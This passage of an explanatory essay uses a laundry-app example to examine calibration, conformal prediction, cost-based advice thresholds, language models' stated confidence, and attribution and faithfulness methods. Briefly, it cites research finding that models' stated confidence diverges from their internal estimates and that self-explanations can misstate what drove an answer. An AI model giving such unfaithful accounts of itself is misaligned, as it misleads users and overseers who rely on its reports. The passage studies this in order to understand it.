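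The correction works only for photos like the ones the developers used to fit it. Guo and colleagues assume that the training, held-out and later photos all come from the same distribution. If the developers fitted *T* on shop photographs, a jumper on a bedroom floor with its brand label cut out may get the same 0.82, but nobody has measured how often such jumpers are wool. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison from 2019 in which accuracy and calibration both got worse as the data moved away from the training distribution. The developers would need labelled bedroom photos to work out the right *T* for them.

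### Naming several fibres instead of one

The app could also print a short list of fibres in place of a single fibre with a percentage. Conformal prediction is a way of building such lists so that they contain the true label with a chosen frequency. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the standard procedure, which would go as follows for the laundry app:

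1. The developers set aside *n* = 500 labelled photos that the model has never seen, and choose an error rate α, here 0.1.
2. For each photo they compute 1 minus the score that the model gave to the true fibre. The result is large when the model was badly wrong.
3. They sort the 500 results from smallest to largest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, which is the 451st. Suppose it is 0.88.
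4. For a new photo, the app lists every fibre with a score of at least 1 − 0.88 = 0.12.

If the jumper's scores are 0.82 for wool, 0.13 for acrylic and 0.05 for everything else together, the app prints "wool or acrylic".

The chance that such a list contains the true fibre is at least 1 − α and, if there are no ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1). Here that means between 90% and 90.2%. The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the model, though a poor model will produce lists too long to be useful. It requires the new photos to come from the same distribution as the 500, so it doesn't cover the bedroom-floor photos either.

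The 90% is an average over both the sets of calibration photos the developers might have collected and the garments themselves. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with one particular set of 1,000 photos, the true figure will typically be between 88% and 92%. The averaging over garments matters more. If 90% of jumpers have a brand label in the collar, the lists could include the true fibre for every jumper with a label and miss it for every jumper without one, and the guarantee would still hold.

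So "wool or acrylic" doesn't mean that this jumper has a 90% chance of being one or the other. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that a guarantee for every individual input is impossible in general. Developers can run the procedure separately for each group they can identify, which gives a guarantee for each group, but they would first have to realise that the brand label matters.

### From the fibre to the washing

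Even if the developers have solved these problems and the 82% is perfectly calibrated, it is still the probability that the jumper is wool, not the probability that hand washing is the right advice.

Suppose the effort of hand washing counts as a loss of 3, whatever the fabric. A warm machine wash has a loss of 0 if the jumper isn't wool and 60 if it is, because the wash ruins it. If the probability of wool is *p*, the expected loss from the warm wash is 60*p*. Hand washing is better when *p* is above 0.05, because 60*p* is then more than 3.

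If the probability that a jumper is wool is 0.82, a warm wash has an expected cost of 49.2, compared with 3 for hand washing. At 0.20, the warm wash's expected cost is still 12, so the app should firmly recommend hand washing even though the jumper is probably acrylic. Even 90% confidence that a jumper is cotton doesn't justify a warm wash if there is a 10% chance that it is wool, because the expected cost would be 6. Of 100 jumpers given an 82% chance of being wool, about 18 will turn out not to have needed hand washing, but it was still the best advice for all 100 given the information available.

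The handwritten rule, with its threshold of 0.7, looks bad by this standard. It would fit these costs only if a hand wash cost 42. A pale jumper with a wool score of 0.60 would get a 40 °C machine wash, at an expected cost of 36, to save its owner 3 in effort. The developers may have picked 0.7 because it sounds like a reasonable degree of certainty about wool, but a threshold for advice has to come from what the mistakes cost. (The costs also vary between owners. Someone washing a jumper that their grandmother knitted might put the loss far above 60.)

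This affects which calibration errors are worth fixing. The best advice is the same whether the true figure for the jumper is 0.82 or 0.70, but it changes between 0.03 and 0.08. The developers' table contains only garments the app labelled "wool", all with scores well above 0.5, so it provides no information about the range where the advice should change. An app could therefore have an excellent ECE and still give advice that ruins jumpers. A 90% prediction set has a similar limitation, because a list that leaves out wool may be wrong in more than 5% of cases.

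Some advice depends on two attributes. Suppose the app recommends a special detergent that is worth buying only if the jumper is both wool and dark. Its confidence is 0.82 for wool and 0.90 for dark dye, so there is an 18% chance that the jumper isn't wool and a 10% chance that it isn't dark. If these never happen together, one of them happens 28% of the time, and the probability that the jumper is both wool and dark is 0.72. If every jumper that isn't dark also isn't wool, the probability is 0.82. The true value must lie between the two:

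0.82 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.72 ≤ P(wool and dark) ≤ 0.82.

If the two predictions are independent, the probability that both are right is 0.82 × 0.90 = 0.738. But they may well not be independent. A blurred photo can spoil both predictions at once, for instance, and if mistakes tend to occur together, the probability that both are right rises towards 0.82. The developers could avoid assuming independence by counting how often both predictions are right in their labelled photos.

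The advice to use cold water, by contrast, needs only one of the two attributes to be true. The probability that the jumper is wool, dark or both is at least 0.90, and if the attributes are independent it is 1 − 0.18 × 0.10 = 0.982. The same two figures can therefore go with a probability of 0.738 for one piece of advice and 0.982 for another, and a user who sees only "wool (82%), dark dye (90%)" has to work out which applies.

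Even if each attribute passes its own threshold, the combination may be unlikely. If the detergent rule required at least 0.7 for wool and at least 0.7 for dark dye, it could fire when the probability of both was as low as 0.4. The joint probability can fall further below the individual ones as attributes are added. Five attributes at 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.59 if they are independent, and it could be as low as 0.5 if they aren't.

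### When a language model states the figure

Developers might send the photo to a language model instead of the image classifier, and ask the model to name the fibre and give its confidence as a percentage. The 82% is then text that the model generated, rather than the score used to select "wool".

The evidence on how well stated confidence matches accuracy is mixed and depends heavily on the task. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025, found that the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists also find in people.

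To measure this pattern, Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to state the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. They took the true probabilities from US life tables. For a margin of one year, the stated probability averaged 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, the stated average was 80.5% and the true figure was 92.0%. The stated probabilities rose as the margin widened, but by much less than the true ones.

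Models that work through a problem before answering were much better calibrated on this task, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for the others. They also rounded less. The other models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers, so an "82%" from one of them would have been unusual.

Three studies include more recent models. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve, and then had it try. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) tested whether models could name the author of a text. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, included a short quiz on reading values from pictures of charts, which is perhaps the nearest of the three to reading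 a fibre from a photo. (It is also a small test, with 102 answers per model from 34 underlying questions.)

| Source | Model | Task | Mean stated confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khaitan and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Open maths problems | 61.7% | 10.3% |
| *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Naming an author | 43% | 5% |
| The same | Gemini 4 Argon | Naming an author | 22.3% | 14.8% |
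| The same | GPT-6.1 Sol | Naming an author | 13.9% | 10.9% |
| Sánchez | GPT-5.6 Sol | Reading charts | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| The same | Claude Fable 5 | Reading charts | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| The same | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reading charts | 97.8% | 84.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated on average when reading charts, but a model from the same family was badly overconfident about open maths problems. Some of that overconfidence probably comes from the maths study's design, because the model picked the problems it rated most highly and so would tend to pick ones it had overrated. Claude models were underconfident in both the authorship test and the chart test. Good calibration on one task is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on another, and none of these tasks involved fabric.

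Nor can developers simply rely on a newer model. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 four-option questions to 15 models. Someone who guessed every answer and stated 25% each time would expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Two models scored 0.103, but five did worse than the guesser. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent models in the comparison. (A Brier score also improves with accuracy, so these differences are not purely differences in calibration.)

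A badly calibrated figure can still be useful for ranking. Among the 87 problems that Khaitan and colleagues counted, a solved problem had a higher stated probability than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. But the model solved three of the eight problems with stated probabilities between 80% and 89%, which averaged 82.5%. Developers could use labelled examples to map such figures onto observed frequencies, much as temperature scaling does for a classifier, though eight problems are far too few to do this reliably.

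Some evidence also suggests that language models contain better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence reflects. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers can read a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy from one direction in a model's internal activity, but that the model's stated confidence follows a different, nearly perpendicular direction. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal estimate substantially reduced calibration error. An app that receives only the model's text cannot access that estimate.

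### How much confidence the listed reasons guarantee

The confidence figure discussed so far applies to one photo. But an explanation that lists a few properties can lead readers to apply it to other cases with those properties, where the displayed confidence may not hold.

Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, studied this for abductive explanations, which come from formal logic. An abductive explanation is a set of feature values that guarantees the model's predicted class, whatever the other features are. The set is minimal, so dropping any one value would break the guarantee. This is a strong form of faithfulness, since a solver proves that the guarantee holds for the model. But the guarantee covers only the class. If the other features change, the confidence can fall almost to the point where the prediction would flip.

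Chagas and colleagues therefore define the minimum confidence threshold of an explanation as the model score closest to the decision boundary among all inputs that fit the explanation. They work with boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees into a score *S*(*x*), and predict class +1 if the score is at least 0 and class −1 otherwise. For an explanation *E*,

MCT(*E*) = the minimum of *S*(*x*′) over all inputs *x*′ that fit *E*, if the predicted class is +1,

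and the maximum instead if the predicted class is −1. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−*S*)), converts a score into a confidence between 0 and 1 for class +1.

In one small example, a model with two trees classifies an iris as the species *setosa* (class −1), and a petal width of 1.9 is enough to guarantee this classification. The first tree outputs −3 or −1, depending on the petal length, and the second always outputs −2, so the total is −5 or −3. The threshold is −3, which guarantees at least 95.3% confidence in *setosa*, although some flowers that fit the explanation get 99.3%.

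Real models had much larger gaps. Chagas and colleagues explained 100 randomly chosen cases from each class in four datasets. In one case from a dataset about people, the model's confidence was 0.98. Five values, including age and occupation, guaranteed the class but a confidence of only 0.51. For emails in class +1 of a spam dataset, average confidence was 0.92 and the average guarantee was 0.52. The gap was smaller for class −1 in a mushroom dataset, where confidence in the predicted class was 0.99 and the guarantee was 0.83.

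Their algorithm can also search for explanations with a stronger guarantee. It starts with all the features and tries removing them one at a time, calculating the worst score still possible after each removal. It keeps any feature whose removal would take that score past a chosen limit. In the 0.98 case, this produced a set of six values that guaranteed 0.89. The new set left out age and occupation, which the old explanation had included. For the spam emails, raising the average guarantee from 0.52 to 0.89 took about 19 features instead of 13. Depending on the dataset and class, the algorithm found a stronger explanation of the same length in between 1% and 34% of cases.

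The same problem could arise in a laundry app that computed its advice from ten attributes but printed only two. "Wool and dark dye, so wash it by hand (98%)" might be correct for the jumper in the photo, but another dark wool jumper could get the same advice at 51% because its other eight attributes differ. The 98% applies to the jumper in the photo, not to every dark wool jumper, so the printed reasons explain less than they seem to.

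These guarantees should be read with caution, however. Chagas and colleagues obtain confidence by applying the sigmoid to the model's raw score, so a guaranteed 0.89 describes the model's output, not how often the model is right. The calculation also lets the unlisted features take any values, including combinations that may never occur in practice, so the real worst case may be milder than the calculated one.

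### When to hold back, and what to print

Under NIST's "knowledge limits" principle, the app should withhold its answer when its confidence is too low. The threshold depends on the consequences of a mistake and on what the app can do instead of answering.

Suppose the app can ask the owner to read the care label, which costs 1 in effort. The owner then washes by hand only if the jumper is wool, so the expected cost of asking is 1 + 3*p*. That is less than the 3 for hand washing if *p* is below 0.67, and less than the 60*p* for a warm wash if *p* is above about 0.018. The best policy has three parts:

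- below 0.018, recommend the warm machine wash
- between 0.018 and 0.67, ask the owner to check the label
- above 0.67, recommend the hand wash without asking

At 0.82 the app should just give its advice. If the label is missing, the choice is again between the two washes, and the threshold returns to 0.05. The app never needs to withhold advice, because a cold hand wash is a safe default. A system that recommends medicines may have no such default, so handing the case to a person may be the only good alternative.

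Abstention helps only if wrong predictions tend to get lower confidence than right ones. In the maths study, Khaitan and colleagues found that the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. Attempting only the first group would have more than doubled the success rate, from 10% to 24%, but the model would still have failed on about three out of four attempts. A confidence threshold also doesn't filter out confident mistakes. If someone sews the wool brand's label into an acrylic jumper, the shortcut model may output "wool" at 0.97, well above any threshold for abstaining.

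Language models don't always abstain for the right reasons, either. When ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked models about the wording of books, most of the refusals they recorded were about copyright rather than uncertainty. They also cite AbstentionBench, an earlier benchmark, for the finding that training models to reason can make them worse at declining unanswerable questions.

When confidence is low, the wording should separate doubt about the fibre from the advice. "Probably acrylic, so wash it by hand" sounds like a mistake because it doesn't mention that the fibre could be wool. "You may want to consider hand washing" is no better, because it makes the advice sound doubtful when only the fibre is uncertain. For a wool score of 0.20, the app could print: "This might be wool (20%). Check the care label. If there isn't one, wash it by hand, cold, because warm water could ruin wool."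 The owner can then see why a small chance of wool matters and how to check the fibre.

The confidence percentage should appear only if the developers have checked its accuracy on photos like the user's. Otherwise "might be wool" is safer, since "20%" implies a measurement that nobody has made. If two fibres are almost equally likely, "wool or acrylic" is more useful than naming only the slightly likelier one.

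The app should also be careful when explaining low confidence. "We can't tell because the photo is too dark" is a claim about the model's internal reasoning, and it may be false, since the real cause could be the missing brand label. The app can instead measure the photo's brightness separately and print "This photo is dark. Try another one in daylight", which is true whatever lowered the score.

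## How can an explanation produced after the fact misdescribe the model?

A designer needs evidence about the model before writing "wool, because of the ribbed knit" or "we can't tell because the photo is too dark". Developers usually look for this evidence with feature attribution, which gives a score to each part of an input. (A language model's self-explanation can also come after the fact, but it has different problems.) Attribution scores depend partly on choices that the user never sees, although they look like measurements of the model.

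### A Shapley value worked out by hand

SHAP, the method that supplied the reasons for the hotel recommendations, gives each feature an estimate of its Shapley value, and with two features anyone can calculate these values exactly. Suppose the developers of the laundry app want to know how much the ribbed knit and the brand label contributed to the wool score of 0.82. They cover one, then the other, then both, and record the score each time:

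| Visible in the photo | Wool score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Knit only | 0.20 |
| Label only | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.82 |

The label's contribution depends on the order in which they uncover the two features. If the label comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.60. If it comes second, it raises it from 0.20 to 0.82. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

φ(label) = ½ (0.60 − 0.10) + ½ (0.82 − 0.20) = 0.56

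φ(knit) = ½ (0.20 − 0.10) + ½ (0.82 − 0.60) = 0.16.

The two values add up to 0.72, the difference between 0.82 and the starting score of 0.10. With more features, the average covers every possible order. Ten features can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so software usually estimates the average.

Here the method exposes the shortcut, since the label gets most of the credit. But the result depends on what replaces a "covered" feature (the baseline). Suppose the developers fill each covered area with the same area from a photo of a plain-knit jumper from the same brand. The label then looks the same whether they cover it or not, so it gets a value of 0, and the knit gets all of the remaining difference, 0.82 − 0.60 = 0.22. Both calculations are correct, but the second hides the shortcut.

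Shapley values also change when two parts of the photo carry the same information. Suppose the photo also shows a paper tag hanging from the sleeve with the brand's name on it. The tag adds nothing while the label is visible, so the score is still 0.82. Without the label, the tag nearly replaces it, giving a score of 0.58 alone and 0.80 with the knit. The Shapley values are now 0.28 for the label, 0.26 for the tag and 0.18 for the knit. The label's value has halved, although the model and its prediction haven't changed.

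*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a difficulty with features that matter only in combination. In its example, two entries in a loan application raise the risk score by 4 when both are present, but neither raises it alone. Two unrelated entries raise it by 3 and 2.5. The Shapley formula divides the joint effect equally, crediting each of the first two entries with 2, so a list of the top two reasons includes only the unrelated entries. Yet correcting either of the omitted entries would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed entry.

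### Maps that hardly depend on the model

For photos, developers often treat each pixel as a feature and make a saliency map by shading each pixel according to the number assigned to it. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed very slightly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the model has learned.

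One test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down until nothing learned was left. The other trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A saliency map that describes what a network has learned should change substantially in both tests.

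Maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer, changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map however many layers were randomised. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. In the laundry app, such a map might outline the ribs of the jumper and persuade everyone that the model relies on the knit, but it would outline them even if the network's weights were random.

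Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of the network, its map still showed the outline of a bird, so someone judging the map by eye could easily have accepted it. But the plus and minus signs were scrambled, and the correlation with the original map fell to about zero once the comparison took signs into account.

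*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the result of the weight test depends on the images used. Guided backpropagation passed on purpose-built tasks where each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label. Failing the test on ordinary photos is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that a method is insensitive to the model on every task.

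The check is still useful. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied it to a model that detects crop diseases, using 40 images of apple plants. After the final classifier was randomised, the new maps had a correlation with the originals of 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad's original maps had pointed to the diseased areas more often than Grad-CAM's, so anyone who checked only that would have judged it the better method. *FedXCrop* attributes much of the SmoothGrad map to low-level image structure, independent of what the classifier learned.

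Passing both tests doesn't show that a map explains the network, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes. A program that shaded pixels at random, using the network's weights to seed its random numbers, would explain nothing but still pass, because its map would change completely whenever the weights changed.

### One prediction, several explanations

Developers who run more than one explanation method often get conflicting explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 had encountered such conflicts. They cared less about the exact numbers than about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

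The researchers then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. One neural network used seven facts about each defendant to classify their risk of reoffending as high or low. For this network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings of those facts for multiple defendants. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.

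On images, agreement between explanation methods ranged from close to almost none. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions for altered copies of an input, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with a version of SHAP when both scored regions of the picture. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to people who use these methods, and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. The paper also cites evidence that someone can deliberately build a model that misleads these methods.

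Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. If the brand label in the photo is so clear that making it slightly fainter wouldn't change the score, its gradient is zero, but covering it completely would still lower the score by 0.62. A chart headed "importance" doesn't show whether it plots the score's sensitivity to small changes in the label or its dependence on the label as a whole. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) argues more generally that methods with such different results can't all be formal versions of one intuitive idea of importance.

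A single method can also give different answers for models that are equally accurate. If the brand label and the paper tag nearly always appear together, one training run may produce a network that relies on the label and another a network that relies on the tag. A ranking that stays the same for both networks must be wrong about one of them, and a ranking that is faithful to each must change. The only way to avoid this choice is to rank the two features as tied. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, presents a theorem that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. The core proof takes four lines, and the preprint includes a version checked by software. The argument is convincing, but it concerns rankings meant to hold across retrained models, so a developer who wants to know about one particular network can give up stability.

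### What an attribution can't reveal about nearby inputs

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if the input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this can fail badly for methods with two properties, both of which SHAP and Integrated Gradients have. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline:

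Σⱼ φⱼ = *f*(*x*) − E[*f*(*X*)], with *X* drawn from the baseline.

It is linear if, whenever a model simply adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

Suppose the wool score depends only on the photo's brightness. This photo scores 0.82, and the baseline photos average 0.50. By completeness, the attribution of brightness must be the whole difference, +0.32, regardless of how the model scores slightly brighter or darker photos. If two models both produce these scores, brightness gets +0.32 in both, even if the score rises with brightness in the first model and falls in the second. A user who reads +0.32 as "a brighter photo would score higher" would be wrong about the second model.

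The theorem extends this to many features and to any method of reading the attributions. Suppose a user has to decide from the attribution whether the score rises or falls near the photo. If they are right at least 90% of the time for every rising model, there are falling models for which they are right at most 10% of the time. In the language of statistical tests,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

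where each term is the user's worst-case success rate for one of the two groups of models. Tossing a coin also gives a total of 1.

The proof requires a class of models flexible enough to behave one way near the photo and quite differently elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. It also requires some of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood of the photo. The proof doesn't apply to linear models, and the plain gradient is reliable for extremely small changes.

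A worst-case theorem leaves open how often the problem occurs with models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and checked the attributions against the networks' real responses to changed inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing, both at showing which direction of change would raise the output and at finding features to which the output was sensitive. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but no method beat guessing by much on images. (The image tests treated single pixels as features, which is a harsh test, since a single pixel rarely matters much.)

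More recent evidence on SHAP is slightly more favourable about the size of effects, but not about their direction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP values for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of altering those features directly. The correlation with the size of the effects was 0.26 in one set-up and 0.28 in the other, and there was no significant correlation with their direction. This is a serious weakness because SHAP charts usually show which features counted for a prediction and which counted against it.

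SHAP calculates its values correctly, and the label's 0.56 in the first example is the average it is defined to be. Readers go wrong if they take it to mean that covering the label would lower the score by 0.56, when the true figure is 0.62, or if they take a value of 0 to mean that the model ignores the label. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the precise question first and then querying the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, the developers can find out whether the app needs the label by covering it and running the app again.

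### Three measures that can contradict each other

If attribution methods disagree, a score for how faithful each explanation is would help. Researchers have proposed many, and Shanklin and colleagues begin with three. In the formulas, *s*(*x*) is the model's score for the prediction it made on input *x*, φ is a list of attributions, and *R* is a set of features that an explanation lists as important.

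Infidelity tests whether the attributions predict how the score responds to a change *I* in the input. It is the average squared error of those predictions, so lower is better:

INFD(φ) = E[(φ · *I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])²].

Sufficiency tests whether the named features are enough on their own. It compares the original score with the score for *x*ᴿ, an input that keeps only those features, and lower is better:

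SUFF(*R*) = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*ᴿ).

Comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction needs the named features. It uses an input without them, and higher is better:

COMP(*R*) = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*).

Two explanations of the wool score for the photo with the knit, the label and the paper tag rank those features differently. The first gives Shapley values of 0.28 for the label, 0.26 for the tag and 0.18 for the knit. The second gives the drop in the score when the developers cover one feature at a time, which is 0.22 for the knit, 0.02 for the label and 0 for the tag. The drops for the label and the tag are tiny because each can substitute for the other. If each explanation includes only its top feature, the first shows the label and the second shows the knit. For infidelity, this example assumes that each change covers one feature, chosen at random.

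| Measure | Shapley values (top: label) | One-at-a-time drops (top: knit) | More faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 0.046 | 0 | Drops |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.22 | 0.62 | Shapley values |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.02 | 0.22 | Drops |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, though neither explanation contains an error. The model gives nearly the same output from the label alone, so "label" scores well on sufficiency. But removing the label hardly changes the output while the tag is there, so "label" scores poorly on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues construct a case with four features and three explanations in which a different explanation scores best on each measure.

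Infidelity can rank the same two explanations differently depending on how many features each change covers. If each change covers two features instead of one, the Shapley values score 0.034 and the drops score 0.12, so the Shapley values now rank better. Covering both the label and the tag lowers the model's score by 0.62, but the one-at-a-time drops add up to only 0.02.

Researchers must also choose what replaces the features they remove. Two common tests, deletion and insertion, remove or restore features in order of importance and track the score. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) examined these tests and found that the ranking of attribution methods depended heavily on the replacement used, such as noise or inpainting, which fills a gap to match its surroundings. A developer could therefore make a favourite method look best by choosing a replacement that suits it.

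*XAI-Units* (2025) identifies the underlying problem as a lack of known correct attributions, so most measures can compare methods only roughly. It proposes unit tests, a programming term for small checks with known answers. These can catch a broken method, but a method that passes them may still fail on a network that nobody understands.

### What the reader takes the explanation to mean

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such measures conflict because "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation is faithful if its claim about the model is accurate, but a list of features doesn't specify what is being claimed. Listing "label" could mean that the label was enough to produce the prediction, or that the prediction required it.

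They write a measure of faithfulness as

Faith(*e*) = 𝒜[ℓ(ω; *s*)], with the comparisons ω drawn from a distribution ν.

Here *e* is the explanation, and ν determines which changed inputs to compare with the original. The assessment ℓ defines a good result for each comparison, and the aggregation 𝒜 combines the results into one number. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Four of the eight show how the choices differ:

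| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Inputs with random changes | How closely the attributions predict the change in score | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs with random sets of features replaced, all sets the same size | The fall in score, paired with the total attribution of the replaced features | Correlation |
| Sufficiency | One input with only the named features | The score stays high | Mean |
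| Comprehensiveness | One input without the named features | The score falls | Mean |

On this account, it makes no sense to ask which measure is correct in general. The designer has to justify each choice by the explanation's form, purpose and governing rules. Shanklin and colleagues examine the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants, and find that even this setting supports some choices and leaves others open.

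Shanklin and colleagues considered and rejected two other possible sources of the disagreement among the measures. The first is that the measures are imperfect estimates of the same quantity, but sufficiency and comprehensiveness would differ even if researchers could compute them perfectly. The second is that researchers disagree about what faithfulness is. For example, some might require the model's internal computation to pass through the features in the explanation, while others might require only that removing those features lowers the score. But all eight measures use the same standard, the model's scores on different inputs.

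That last argument is weaker than it looks, because their framework admits only measures that compare scores on different inputs, so the eight were bound to share that standard. They do limit their conclusion to measures of this kind and leave out tests that retrain the model. But because of this shared standard, a good result on any of the eight is evidence about how the model behaves, and only indirectly about its internal reasoning.

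The idea that faithfulness is incomplete comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). They studied explanations that highlight words in a text, and distinguished what caused the model's decision from the behaviour that people attribute to the model when they see the highlights. An explanation can be accurate about the cause and still mislead. Suppose a saliency map correctly marks the jumper's brand label. A user may assume that the app read the word "wool" on it, when the model responded only to a red rectangle. Jacovi and Goldberg would call an explanation fully faithful only if its causal account is accurate and matches what people take it to mean. Shanklin and colleagues agree that the reader's interpretation matters, but also ask what entitles anyone to attribute a particular claim to an explanation.

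An attribute-based explanation has an advantage here because it gives only the attributes the model predicted and its confidence in them, not its internal reasoning. The developers can check "Wool (82%)" against a log, and none of the ways saliency maps fail would make it false.

The word "because" can remove some of that advantage, even if the app uses a handwritten rule that anyone can read. Under the laundry app's rule, wool and dark dye are each enough for cold water. Suppose the app prints "Cold water, because it's wool". This is true if it means that wool was enough, but false if it means that the app would otherwise have recommended warm water, since the dark dye would still have led to cold. Removing only the dye wouldn't change the advice either, so a test that removes one attribute at a time gives neither attribute any credit, while Shapley values give each half. If the sentence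 means only that cold water is sensible for wool, it would be true however the app had computed its advice.

These readings differ even though the rule is fully known, so better wording would solve the problem, but a better attribution method wouldn't. "Wool and dark dye each call for cold water" describes the rule accurately and doesn't suggest that the advice would change without the wool. For the advice to hand wash, "because it's wool" is true on all three readings, since only wool leads to hand washing under the rule.

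### Right about the model, wrong about the world

Some researchers use "faithful" differently. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, defines it as how well an explanation reflects the true relationships between features and outcomes in the data. He simulated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula, trained several accurate models on them, and calculated Shapley values for each model. In the formula, the share of available credit in use mattered slightly more than late payments (25 against 24), but the Shapley values for one network reversed that order (22.6 against 25.4).

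Li treats such differences as a sign that no single explanation can be trusted to show the truth. But the network may give more weight to late payments than the formula does. An explanation that shows this is faithful to the network, even though it is wrong about credit scores.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that many popular methods can give importance to a feature that has no statistical association with the outcome. Suppose the laundry app judges how dark a jumper is from the brightness of its pixels. The same dark jumper might measure 70 in a bright room and 30 in a dim one, so the model also measures the wall behind it. The wall measures 50 in the bright room and 10 in the dim one, and subtracting it from the jumper's brightness gives 20 both times. The model relies on the wall, so a faithful attribution should give it importance. But a user would be wrong to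 conclude that bright walls go with pale jumpers, because the wall is useful only for correcting for the room's lighting.

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* argues that a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it aren't enough to show how the world works. Even if the model predicts every outcome correctly and the explanation describes the model accurately, the model may reach its predictions by a different process from the one that produces the outcomes.

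Suppose every wool jumper in a shop is dark and every other jumper is pale. A model could correctly predict from colour alone which jumpers will shrink in a warm wash, and an explanation could faithfully report that it used colour. That wouldn't show that dark dye makes jumpers shrink. To test that hypothesis, someone would have to wash a pale wool jumper and a dark cotton one. The paper allows that explanations can suggest hypotheses that then need support from elsewhere.

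## Can a language model report its own reasoning?

If the laundry app runs on a language model that accepts photos, users don't need an attribution method to get an account of its reasoning. They can type "How did you know it was wool?", and the app might reply, "I looked at the texture of the knit." This is a self-explanation, a language model's own statement of why it gave an answer. It sounds like testimony, because a person who gave the same reply would presumably remember looking at the texture. But the model generates the reply in the same way as any other text, and the brand label may still have determined the answer. (Sarkar, in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024), calls such statements "exoplanations" because they lie outside the output they explain.)

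### From activations to the final explanation

A model's "reasoning" can mean several things, and a user may see only some of them. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) sort these meanings into four access tiers, starting with the one closest to the computation. The last column applies the tiers to an invented version of the jumper.

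| Tier | What it contains | For the jumper |
|---|---|---|
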